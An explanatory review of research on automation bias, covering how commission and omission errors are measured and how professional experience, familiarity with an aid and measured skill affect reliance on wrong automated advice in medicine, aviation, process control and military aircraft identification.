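# Automation bias in medicine and other high-stakes work: how experience affects commission and omission errors

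## What automation bias is and how its two kinds of error are measured

Automation bias is relying on an automated cue instead of looking for and weighing information oneself. Many people in high-stakes jobs now use aids that detect problems, give warnings or make recommendations, such as flight computers that announce faults, software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, and prescribing systems that warn of dangerous drug combinations. These aids are usually right, and people generally do better with them than without them. Errors occur when the cue is wrong or missing and the person has stopped looking for other information.

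The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s, in research on cockpits. They described automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that drew on experts nominated by more than 30 countries, describes automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. It finds evidence of the bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. In one randomised experiment it cites, 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a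 wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably.

The evidence on whether long practice protects people from automation bias is mixed, partly because researchers have measured different things under the same name. Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt published the standard review of the older literature in 2012. They covered 74 papers and judged automation bias to be a "fairly robust" effect, according to a legal paper, *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (2012), gives a longer version of the review, and most of the distinctions between measures below come from it.

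### Commission errors and omission errors

A commission error happens when someone acts on wrong automated advice, either without checking it or despite contrary evidence. PSQH's patient safety article *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes a hospital case. A doctor ordered 300 mg of Dilantin, a seizure drug, but the automated dispensing cabinet's screen showed 300 mg of long-acting diltiazem, a heart drug. The nurse noticed that the screen and the medication record disagreed but assumed the screen was correct, and the patient received the heart drug. By the next morning the patient had low blood pressure and a slow pulse.

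The cockpit example comes from Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on laboratory experiments with students. In one task, participants flew a simulated aircraft while a monitoring aid told them which buttons to press. Sometimes the gauges or map on the same display contradicted the aid. Participants knew that the gauges and map were always accurate and that the aid was not, but many pressed the button anyway. Some may never have looked at the gauges, whereas the nurse did look but discounted what she or he saw. Both are commission errors, but a reminder to check would have helped only those who hadn't checked.

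An omission error is a failure to notice or act on a problem because the aid did not flag it. In Skitka's simulator, a gauge drifts into its red zone, no prompt appears, and the participant does nothing. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave medical students lists of medicines to prescribe for imaginary patients. Each list contained one drug that was unsafe for that patient. When the software gave no alert, most students prescribed the unsafe drug.

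Researchers use "omission" for two different situations. In the simulator and the prescribing study, the aid gives no signal. In much of diagnostic medicine, it gives an explicit all-clear, such as a label reading "normal" or a low risk score. Goddard's definition covers both. The difference may matter in practice, as *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias is said to be strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. Because an explicit all-clear is also advice, accepting a wrong one could strictly be called a commission error. Here, an omission error means that the aid failed to flag a problem and the person missed it too, whether the screen was blank or read "normal".

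The two errors correspond to the two ways a detector can fail. False-positive advice reports a problem that is absent, or rates one as more serious than it is, and can lead to commission errors. False-negative advice misses a problem or rates it too low, and can lead to omission errors. In a diagnostic test, false positives that people accept lower specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared), and false negatives lower sensitivity (the share of diseased cases correctly caught). Goddard's thesis reverses these pairings at one point, apparently by mistake.

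A commission error means following the aid's wrong advice, which doesn't always mean doing something to the patient. In the prescribing study, it meant withholding a safe medicine because of a false alarm. Some wrong advice is also hard to classify as leading to either commission or omission. If an aid suggests pneumonia for a patient with a clot in the lung, the doctor may both accept a disease that is absent and miss one that is present.

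Automation complacency is a related problem in which people monitor an automated system too little and miss its failures. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of research on both, links complacency to situations where several tasks compete for attention. It treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to each. They are hardest to tell apart in omission errors, since an operator who misses an unannounced fault has by definition monitored badly. For this reason, Goddard regards commission errors as clearer evidence of automation bias. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found that automation bias also occurs without heavy multitasking, in single tasks that are typically diagnostic and in which the aid's output is laborious to check. Most medical experiments use tasks of this kind.

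### Three ways to count the errors

All the usual measures rest on wrong-advice cases, meaning test cases in which the aid's output is incorrect, usually by design. The simplest is a plain error rate:

*wrong-advice error rate = wrong answers on wrong-advice cases ÷ all answers on wrong-advice cases*

This method requires little more than planted errors and a reliable record of the right answers. Goddard objects that it also counts people who would have gone wrong anyway. The prescribing study shows how much that can matter. With faulty software, the students made omission errors in 77.8% of scenarios and commission errors in 64.3%, so by this method they were more prone to omission.

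Lyell and colleagues also had the students work without any alerts, which gives an unaided baseline and makes a subtraction possible:

*excess error rate = wrong-advice error rate − error rate on the same or equivalent cases without the aid*

Without alerts, the students missed the unsafe drug in 49.1% of scenarios but withheld the safe one in only 7.4%. Subtracting these rates leaves an excess of 28.7 percentage points for omission and 56.9 for commission, which makes commission the larger error instead of omission. Students find unsafe drugs hard to spot anyway, but few would withhold a safe drug unless a false alarm prompted them.

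The subtraction is fair only if the conditions are comparable. Lyell and colleagues gave each of their 120 students scenarios with correct alerts, incorrect alerts and no alerts, and randomised which scenarios appeared in which condition. Skitka compared separate groups, one with a monitoring aid and one that had never had it. The aid failed to announce six events. Participants with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, and those without it missed 0.18. She could not make the same comparison for commission errors, because participants without the aid received no directives to follow. Lyell and colleagues could, because they counted how often students left a safe drug off the chart, which can happen with or without an alert.

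The same comparison can be expressed as a ratio. Goddard pooled four controlled studies, three on reading electrocardiograms (ECGs) and one on checking drug orders. People were wrong 231 times out of 427 with erroneous computer output and 172 times out of 407 without it, and the pooled risk of error was 1.26 times as high with the erroneous output (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44). Wrong advice therefore increased errors, but many of the 231 would have occurred anyway. How two of the ECG studies compare depends on the measure used. In the study by Hillson and colleagues, the error rate was 87% with the wrong computer reading and 70% without it. In the study by Southern and colleagues, the rates were 40% and 25.5%. The raw error rate with the wrong reading was more than twice as high in Hillson's study as in Southern's, but the increases were similar (17 and 15 percentage points), and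 the ratio was higher in Southern's study (1.57 against 1.24).

Lyell and Coiera found that few studies reported whether automation bias was statistically significant against a control condition. Some researchers instead compare cases with wrong advice to cases with right advice, but that difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from right advice. In the prescribing study, students made omission errors in 8.3% of scenarios when the alerts were correct, about 69 percentage points lower than when the software was incorrect. Roughly 41 of those points reflect the help from correct alerts, and the other 29 or so reflect the harm from incorrect ones.

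Goddard prefers a measure that follows individual answers. A negative consultation is a switch from a correct first judgment to a wrong one after seeing the aid's output:

*negative-consultation rate = switches from right to wrong ÷ all cases judged before and after advice*

She calls it the clearest measure of automation bias because it doesn't count answers that were wrong from the start. In four studies she reviewed, the rate ranged from 6% to 11% of cases. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a rate of about 7% among 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in front of them.

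Those percentages look small partly because of their denominators. In Goddard's own experiment, 26 general practitioners answered 20 prescribing questions each, before and after seeing computer advice that was wrong 30% of the time. Switches from a right answer to a wrong one made up 5.2% of the 520 answers, or about 27. If all of these switches followed wrong advice, they amount to 17% of the 156 wrong-advice cases. The doctors' first answers were right only about half the time, so perhaps 79 of those cases began with a correct answer, and the rate among them would be around 34%. Two studies could therefore report 5% and 34% for the same behaviour.

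The design has to record a first judgment before the aid appears, and this has drawbacks. Having to commit to an answer makes people examine the case, so the method cannot easily show what happens when the aid replaces the examination altogether, which is how many omission errors arise. When weeks separate the two judgments, as in the pathology experiment, some answers would have changed without any advice. Goddard adds that the older studies mostly reported negative consultations in passing and without a control.

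Switches from wrong to right also matter. In Goddard's experiment, the advice produced them in 13.1% of answers, for a net gain of about 8 percentage points. A doctor who ignored the computer entirely would have had no negative consultations but also none of that gain, so a group that resists bad advice may simply be resisting all advice.

### Why the baseline matters when groups differ in experience

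Suppose junior and senior doctors judge the same cases, first without an aid and then with an aid that is wrong on every case. The numbers are invented.

| | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the aid | 60% | 85% |
| Correct with wrong advice | 40% | 65% |
| Wrong-advice error rate | 60% | 35% |
| Excess error rate | 20 points | 20 points |
| Ratio of error rates, aided to unaided | 1.5 | 2.3 |
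| Share of correct answers lost | 33% | 24% |

Wrong advice from the aid raised the error rate by 20 percentage points in both groups, so juniors were no more susceptible to it than seniors. Juniors made more errors when the advice was wrong (60% against 35%), but the same 25-point gap existed without the aid. Reporting only the error rates under wrong advice would make juniors look far more susceptible, because those rates combine errors from low skill with errors from bias.

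Subtraction doesn't fully settle which group is harmed more, either. As a ratio, the harm looks worse for the seniors, whose errors more than doubled from a low base, and at least one experiment on diagnosing ear infections reports its results as ratios. As a share of the correct answers each group had to lose, the harm is worse for the juniors (the last row assumes that nobody moved from wrong to right). Low unaided accuracy also limits the possible drop, since a group that gets only 15% right unaided cannot fall by 20 percentage points, however credulous its members are.

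The raw error rate measures how often patients will get a wrong answer when the software fails, and by that standard juniors are the bigger worry. The excess error rate, reported with the baseline used to calculate it, is the least misleading single number for judging whether experience protects against the influence of bad advice.

### Three things that "experience" can mean

Job experience is years or volume of practice in the profession or task. Tool experience is previous use of the aid or similar aids, including seeing them fail. Measured skill is accuracy on the task without the aid. Researchers often call any of these "experience", but a person can have a lot of one and little of another. A consultant with thirty years in practice may have first used the software last week, while a resident may have used it every day since medical school. Years in practice also indicate skill only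 roughly, for instance in a senior radiologist who reads few mammograms.

Experience with the task and experience with the aid may have opposite effects. PSQH describes the evidence as conflicting. It reports that people seem to rely less on technology as they gain experience and confidence in their own decisions, but that familiarity with the technology can make them less alert to its mistakes. In Goddard's review, several studies linked inexperience at the task to more automation bias, and one found that experience with the specific aid made people worse at monitoring it. Goddard also suggests that experience with an aid could help by teaching users how reliable it is and that they need to check its output. That presumably depends a lot on whether they have ever caught it in an error.

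Job experience, tool experience and measured skill also change over time. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. Those clinicians had gained experience in the job and with the tool but lost measured skill.

A study of one kind of experience therefore provides little evidence about the others unless it measures or controls them. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, as *Augmentation or erosion* describes it, grouped radiologists by job experience and began with a short run of correct suggestions from what they took to be a new AI product. Because the radiologists were new to the tool and had at first seen it succeed, the experiment cannot show how they would behave after two years of use and a few memorable failures. If the more experienced radiologists in such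 a study show less automation bias, the reason could be their years of practice or that they read the images more accurately to begin with. Only a test of each reader without the AI would help separate these explanations.

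## Airline pilots and students in simulated cockpits

Research on checklists gave an early sign that automation could mislead trained professionals. Pilots use checklists in routine procedures and emergencies, and US accident investigators had cited improper use of them in several crashes. Electronic checklists can keep track of skipped items, but Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) warned in *Electronic Checklists* that they might solve some problems and create others. The paper also reported a flight simulation built around an engine shutdown. The automated display showed one engine as severely damaged, while the traditional instruments indicated that the other engine was damaged. According to the trade publication Aviation Today, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, as the automation wrongly advised, compared with 25% of crews with paper checklists.

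The paper group provides a rough baseline. If the groups were otherwise alike, about a quarter of crews would have made the error without the electronic checklist, and the electronic checklist accounts for the other 50 percentage points. Everyone in the simulator was a pilot, so professional training was not enough to prevent commission errors. These results don't show whether training reduced them, and the later cockpit experiments don't clearly show this either.

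### Pilots who shut down a healthy engine

Mosier and Skitka, with Susan Heers and Mark Burdick, published the best-known pilot experiment in 1998. Professional "glass-cockpit" pilots, whose aircraft have computer screens in place of most of the old dials, flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The experimenters planned several automation failures. In some, the automation gave no warning when something went wrong, so pilots could make an omission error. They missed about 55% of these silent failures.

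The experimenters tested for commission errors with a false message of an engine fire on the aircraft's central alerting display. Before the flights, Aviation Today reports, they had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Every pilot shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

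The pilots therefore knew the right rule and broke it. They already knew what a real problem looks like and which signs to check, and had heard this again shortly before they needed it. That knowledge is the most obvious protection that experience offers, but it did not prevent their error.

When the pilots described how they had reached the decision, 67% recalled at least one confirming sign of fire that had not been there. The researchers called this effect phantom memory, and it involved cues that pilots would expect to see in a real fire. Interviews after an incident are therefore poor evidence of whether anyone checked, since a pilot may sincerely report a check that never happened or an instrument reading that never appeared. The effect may also depend on expertise, because someone who had never learned the signs of an engine fire would have fewer expected cues to misremember. This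 is only a guess, since the experiment had no novice group.

Experienced pilots made both kinds of error, missing 55% of the silent failures and all making the error on the fire event, but the study included no novices, so it is unclear whether beginners would have made more or fewer errors. Because every pilot made the fire error, comparing the pilots with one another couldn't show what made some more prone to it than others. The study also didn't measure how many of the silent failures pilots would have missed without automated help, and they might have missed some of the same ones.

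### Feeling accountable

Mosier and her colleagues designed the 1998 experiment partly to test a remedy. Psychologists had found that people make fewer judgment errors of many kinds when they expect to have to justify themselves to others. The researchers therefore gave pilots different instructions about how accountable they would be for their performance, but the difference had no significant effect.

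Pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it against other cues, and they made fewer errors. Every pilot shut down the engine, so the difference in errors presumably came from the silent failures. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had already reported, from one experiment with students and one with commercial pilots, that people who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation verified more and made fewer automation-related errors. Its account of the experiment with pilots is apparently an early report of the same study.

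These results do not establish that a sense of responsibility protects people from automation bias. The manipulation that could have shown cause and effect failed in the pilots, and the researchers found the correlation by sorting the pilots afterwards. Conscientious people may both feel accountable and check their instruments, and pilots who had checked a lot might have described themselves as accountable because of it. The finding does suggest that professionals with similar jobs differ a good deal in how much they verify, and that something other than professional status accounts for part of the difference.

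### Students with and without an automated aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick supplied the missing baseline in an experiment published in 1999, which gave 80 undergraduates a simplified version of a pilot's work. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target, which took most of their attention. Meanwhile, they had to watch a map and press a red or blue button whenever their aircraft passed a marker of that colour. They also had to watch a set of gauges and press the right button when a needle entered a red zone. If they missed it, the gauge went back to normal after ten seconds.

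After two five-minute practice flights, the students flew eight longer ones with 100 events in total. Half the students had the monitoring aid, which failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive for another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 (3%). Nearly all of the omission errors were therefore due to the aid's presence rather than the difficulty of the task. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (65%). Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

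Skitka's discussion of these results gives the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, which would mean that they missed about 2.1 of the six. This conflicts with the reported mean of 2.44 missed, which is almost certainly right. A mean of 2.44 missed leaves 3.56 noticed. Adding the 83.03 correct responses to the 88 ordinary events and the 2.08 wrong directives resisted gives 88.67, exactly the total that Skitka reports. The 65% is probably the commission error rate, copied by mistake. Aviation Today's account of the published article gives error rates of 41% for omission and 65% for commission, which match the means.

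Students without the aid averaged 83.68 out of 100, and students with it averaged 88.67. The aid added about 11 correct responses on the ordinary events, but students lost about two to omission errors and four to commission errors, for a net gain of about five. A student who followed the aid on every event would have scored 88. The aided students did barely better than that, even though they had reliable gauges and could in principle have caught every one of the aid's mistakes.

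Exaggerated faith in the aid's accuracy doesn't explain this. The aid correctly announced 94% of events, but the students' average estimate was 81%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its directives by about as much. They leaned heavily on a device that they thought was wrong nearly one time in five. (Whether it is unreasonable to monitor a mostly reliable aid lightly is a separate matter.)

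The students' answers to a questionnaire hint at what did matter. Those who said that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omission and 0.66 for commission. In Aviation Today's report, Skitka and her colleagues compare this to social loafing, the tendency of people to try less hard in a group, with the computer as the other member of the team. Students who thought the aid gave bad directives more often made fewer errors. Skitka's text wrongly describes this last result as though confidence in the aid went with fewer errors, but the measure was the students' estimate of how often the aid had failed. With 39 students and a questionnaire given after the flights, the direction of cause is unclear. Students who had been checking the gauges would have caught more of the failures and so given higher estimates.

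### Failing to look or looking and disregarding

A person can make a commission error by never looking at the other instruments, or by looking and giving them too little weight. More experience could plausibly help people who don't look by making it a habit to scan the instruments, and help those who look but discount what they see by teaching them how far to trust each source.

To separate the two, Skitka removed the flying from the task. She gave 70 students a written scenario modelled on the 1992 checklist study. The students imagined a bang, a smell of smoke and an aircraft that had become hard to handle. The computer reported that engine 1 was on fire and recommended turning it off, while the gauges showed engine 1 as normal and engine 2 as failing. Each student chose between the engines 18 times, with changes in the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and in whether an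 airport was nearby or far away. Before they began, Skitka checked that they understood which source recommended what.

Overall, the students did not favour the computer over the gauges. Their average was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer). They mostly chose whichever source was more reliable, and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. This counts against the idea that people look at conflicting evidence and discount it because a computer disagrees, since that should have led the students to favour the computer.

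Individual responses clustered on either side of zero, at about −0.33 and +0.33, so some students leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer. Of the many personality traits Skitka measured, only closed-mindedness was related to a preference for the computer, and only weakly (a correlation of 0.26). With so many traits tested, that result could easily be chance.

Students might also have made errors in the simulator because they were inclined to act, since the aid usually told them to do something while the gauges implied that they should do nothing or something else. In a further scenario with 69 students, a car's computer warned of engine trouble while the gauges looked normal, or the gauges showed trouble while the computer reported none. The average preference was again close to zero (−0.01).

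Skitka concluded that commission errors in the simulator came mainly from a failure to check. Her evidence partly supports this for students. It shows that people can weigh a computer against other instruments sensibly when they are shown both and told how reliable each is, but not what they do with a gauge they have only half noticed while busy steering. It also doesn't establish what happened to the pilots in the false fire alarm, whose phantom memories make their accounts of what they looked at unreliable. And the nurse in the hospital case described earlier trusted the screen despite seeing the contradiction.

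### Two-person crews and training

Airliners normally have two pilots, and one might catch what the other misses, so studies of people working alone might overstate the danger. But two people might also make more errors than one. In one study of social loafing, groups made more than twice as many errors as individuals at spotting brief flashes on a screen.

Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 of whom flew the simulator alone and 96 in pairs. Both students in a pair were responsible for watching for events. One also steered and pressed the buttons, while the other was given 75 multiplication problems as a stand-in for a co-pilot's other duties. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives.

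Pairs did no better than individuals on either kind of error. Across all conditions, participants averaged 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of a possible six of each. The co-pilots' arithmetic may partly explain why pairs did no better, and undergraduates who have just met lack an airline crew's established division of work. Still, the result shows that adding a second person doesn't automatically prevent errors when that person is also busy.

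The experiment also compared three kinds of instruction. One group was told only that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map, and a second group was told that they must. A third group was also told to verify the directives, and was taught about automation bias, including what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Separately, half of the participants saw the word "Verify" on the screen next to every directive.

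| Instruction | Mean commission errors out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Told that they could verify | 3.84 |
| Told that they must verify | 3.31 |
| Told about automation bias and its errors | 2.59 |

Participants who learned about the errors made significantly fewer commission errors than those given either of the other instructions. Telling participants to verify had no reliable effect without an explanation of the errors, and the on-screen reminder made no difference. None of these measures reduced omission errors.

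An abstract for a 1998 conference paper on this work reports, probably by mistake, that the training reduced omission errors rather than commission errors. Skitka's NASA report gives the group means and the statistical test for commission errors, and states that the training had no effect on omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the experiment in 2000 as *Automation bias and errors*, and that article's abstract also reports that the training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

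This pattern makes sense if most commission errors come from a failure to check. A directive gives people who have learned that directives can be wrong an obvious time to look at the gauges. To catch an unannounced failure, they have to scan constantly, even during long stretches when nothing is wrong, and a short briefing is unlikely to sustain that. The benefit was limited even for commission errors, as the best-informed students still followed 43% of the wrong directives.

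In a parallel experiment published in 2001, Mosier and colleagues tested 48 professional pilots in a more realistic simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. These crews also showed automation bias, despite display changes and explicit training to verify what the automation was doing. However, the pilots flew only in pairs, as Skitka points out. Any claim that professional crews do no better than single pilots therefore depends on comparing them with people in other experiments. The evidence that a second person doesn't help is stronger for students, because Skitka assigned them to work alone or in pairs on the same task.

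### What the pilots and students can tell us about experience

The research programme tested students and professionals side by side, which invites a comparison. On the face of it, the pilots did worse.

| | Airline pilots, 1998 | Students, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent failures missed | about 55% | 41% |
| False alerts or directives followed | 100% | 65% |
| Same silent failures missed without the aid | not measured | 3% |
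| What the false advice concerned | an engine fire | map markers and gauges |
| Preparation for the task | professional flying | two five-minute practice flights |

The pilots and students did different tasks, so the first two rows don't show that experience increases errors. The pilots had one dramatic alarm, which in real life might call for a fast response, while the students had six minor ones that required the press of a button. The silent failures also differed, and some may have been harder to spot on a realistic flight deck than in four panels on a student's screen. The students also had a guarantee that their gauges were never wrong. These differences alone could produce a gap of 14 or 35 percentage points in either direction.

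Even on an identical task, a glass-cockpit pilot would bring years of experience with both the job and automation that nearly always works, and the two kinds of experience could affect errors in opposite ways. Later process-control experiments directly varied people's experience with the aid, which the cockpit studies did not.

The parallel studies show that the basic findings from students carry over to professionals. Both groups missed problems that the automation failed to announce and followed it when it was wrong. In both, people who felt accountable made fewer errors, and the errors persisted when participants worked in pairs. This is useful because researchers can run far more experiments with undergraduates than with airline pilots. However, these similarities don't establish whether students and pilots make the errors equally often.

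A fairer comparison gives both groups the same task, with and without the aid. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* compared novices and certified airport screeners in this way as they searched X-ray images of bags. The novices detected more with the aid than without it, but still less than the screeners. The screeners' detection rates were high, and the aid did not change them. Yet the screeners followed the aid more than the novices did, both when it raised an alarm and when it did not.

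Experts' own accuracy explains that last result more simply than greater automation bias does, because a screener who can see the knife will agree with an aid that has also found it. More accurate people agree more often with a mostly correct aid, so researchers can't learn much about automation bias from agreement rates unless they look separately at the cases where the aid was wrong. The cockpit experiments did this, but never with experts and novices doing the same task.

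The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the literature in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that automation bias occurs in naive and expert participants, affects teams as well as individuals, and cannot be prevented by training or instructions. They also found complacency in novices and experts, and judged that simple practice does not overcome it.

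Their statement about training is compatible with the student experiment only if "prevented" means eliminated, because students briefed about automation bias made about a third fewer commission errors than students given the usual instructions. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine show that experts are not immune. But the conclusion that the bias "occurs in both" experts and novices would hold even if it were half as common among experts, or twice as common.

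## Experience with the automated aid: process control and national security

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran experiments on how experience with an aid affects errors. The participants were engineering students who had never seen the task or the aid, so the experimenters could vary experience with the aid and little else. In training, some students saw the aid fail, while others only heard that it might.

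### A simulated life-support system

The students supervised a computer simulation of a space capsule's life-support system, which regulates oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. The system runs itself until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An alarm light then turns on, and the operator has to work out which of nine faults has occurred and order the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes a minute, during which the operator controls the affected part by hand. If the repair was wrong, the light stays red. The operator also has two side jobs, recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and clicking on an icon whenever it appears.

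An automated aid raises the alarm and names the fault. Some versions also list the steps to take, and the most automated version carries them out once the operator agrees. The operator can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent readings, which stay hidden until clicked and disappear after ten seconds. The experimenters decided beforehand which readings would confirm or rule out each diagnosis. The software logged each click, and they scored verification as the share of those readings the operator opened before ordering a repair. The log is more reliable than the pilots' memories, although it shows only that a reading was on the screen.

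Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 students for several hours and warned those who would use the aid that it was not perfect. Fourteen students worked without it. In the main session, the aid gave the other 42 students 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis, while one of the 14 students without the aid (7%) misdiagnosed the same fault, so the wrong advice raised the error rate by about 36 percentage points. The share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly between versions of the aid.

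In other experiments by the same group, the share of students who followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis ranged from about 20% to 74%. The samples were small, and the experiment with the highest rate had 23 students. Those students had also opened only about 60% of the readings relevant to each diagnosis, whereas students in the 2012 experiment opened over 90% of a shorter list of essential ones. Even in the 2012 experiment, students checked less thoroughly when checking took more work. They completed 97.6% of the essential steps when two readings were enough, but 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system to tell two possible faults apart.

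### Checking without noticing

Of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to check it, and those readings clearly contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they did when the aid was right, while those who missed it spent the same time as usual.

Manzey and colleagues investigated this in a second experiment, with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the eleven students who had accepted it, six had skipped some readings. The other five had opened them all, but only one could report the contradiction. Three remembered a nitrogen flow as normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. The pilots' phantom memories may have arisen in a similar way.

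In the two experiments, operators made 16 of the 29 commission errors after opening the right readings, so a rule requiring them to open those readings would not have prevented those 16. Failure to check, which Skitka had considered the main cause of commission errors, explains fewer than half of the 29.

### What changes once the aid has failed

In the second experiment, half the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All students then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong diagnosis that served as the test. The table shows how many students followed that last diagnosis.

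| Correct diagnoses before the test | Had never seen a wrong diagnosis | Had seen one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Seeing one failure therefore reduced commission errors by about 16 percentage points. The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to seven people.

The effect on checking was smaller. Manzey and colleagues tracked checking in the longer sessions, where students who had seen a failure opened 97.4% of the essential readings and the others opened 92.0%. This gap persisted even though the students' trust in the aid slowly recovered as it kept giving correct diagnoses. The researchers infer that the extra checking made commission errors less likely. However, the two groups made almost the same number of commission errors in those sessions (two and three), and nearly all of the overall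 difference came from the short sessions. The protection may have faded after 20 correct diagnoses even though the students kept checking, or the groups may have been too small to reveal it.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) studied omission errors by making the aid stay silent when some faults occurred. During training, half the students used an aid that missed two of ten faults, and the experimenter told them how many faults they had detected. The other students used an aid that missed nothing, but both groups heard the same warning that it could fail. In the test, students who had experienced misses opened about 19 readings a minute while the aid was silent, compared with about 14 for the others.

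When the aid missed its first fault in the test, 18% of the students who had experienced misses in training overlooked the fault, compared with 80% of the others. At the second miss, the rates were 18% and 22%. The second group seems to have learned about as much from a single miss during the test as the first group had learned from training. The advantage of training is that the first failure can do no harm there. Some of the benefit may have come from practice at finding unannounced faults, not only from learning that the aid could miss them.

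The lesson did not carry over to the aid's diagnoses, which both groups checked to a similar extent. At the end of the test, after the aid had missed two faults, 74% of all the students followed a wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who made omission errors were no more likely than the rest to make commission errors. Bahner and colleagues describe the reverse pattern in an earlier experiment, where trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent.

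Trainees therefore probably need to see both kinds of failure. Practice with silent failures may also reduce omission errors, which the briefings in the cockpit research did not do.

Most users of a good aid have the opposite experience, a long run of successes. Giving students 20 correct diagnoses instead of 5 made no significant difference to commission errors, but we can't infer much about years at work from a couple of hours in a simulator. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email from Tesla's then president, who had tested the company's driver-assistance system: "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits". Using an aid can also affect measured skill. When Manzey and colleagues took the aid away, students who had used the most automated version were slightly worse at stabilising the system by hand than they had been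 at the start, while the other aided students had improved.

### Knowledge of AI in nine countries

People can know a lot about AI in general without having used a particular aid. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether this general background affects how people use AI advice in a national security task. Their participants were 9,000 adults from the general public rather than practitioners, with 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

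Participants had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten partly obscured aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice, described to them as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing. They scored each person's AI background by combining quiz answers, how much the person had heard about AI, and the person's experience with programming and AI applications.

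The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest background score, 25% for those with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. In their view, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, those who know a little rely on it too much, and the best informed understand its limits.

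The fall at the highest background scores is weaker than these figures suggest. Horowitz and Kahn's published coefficients give 16% only for a score of 1, but the highest score in the sample was 0.86, for which they give about 19%, almost the same as for the least informed. The raw switching rates also rose and then fell, so the curve may well be real, but its upper end is based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

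Horowitz and Kahn counted every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, which is a bigger limitation for the study of automation bias. Participants classified only about 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so many of their switches were probably improvements. The curve describes reliance on AI and doesn't show who makes the most commission errors. Measured skill also affected reliance. People who got every practice aircraft wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right.

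### West Point cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked separately at responses to wrong AI advice. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants who were of similar age and had attended university. The analysis covered the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer. After adjustment for AI background, practice accuracy and other differences, cadets switched to the wrong answer in 8.3% of cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 18.2% for civilians.

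These switches are negative consultations. Cadets made fewer of them, even though they were right more often in the practice rounds (77% against 52%) and so probably had more correct answers to switch from.

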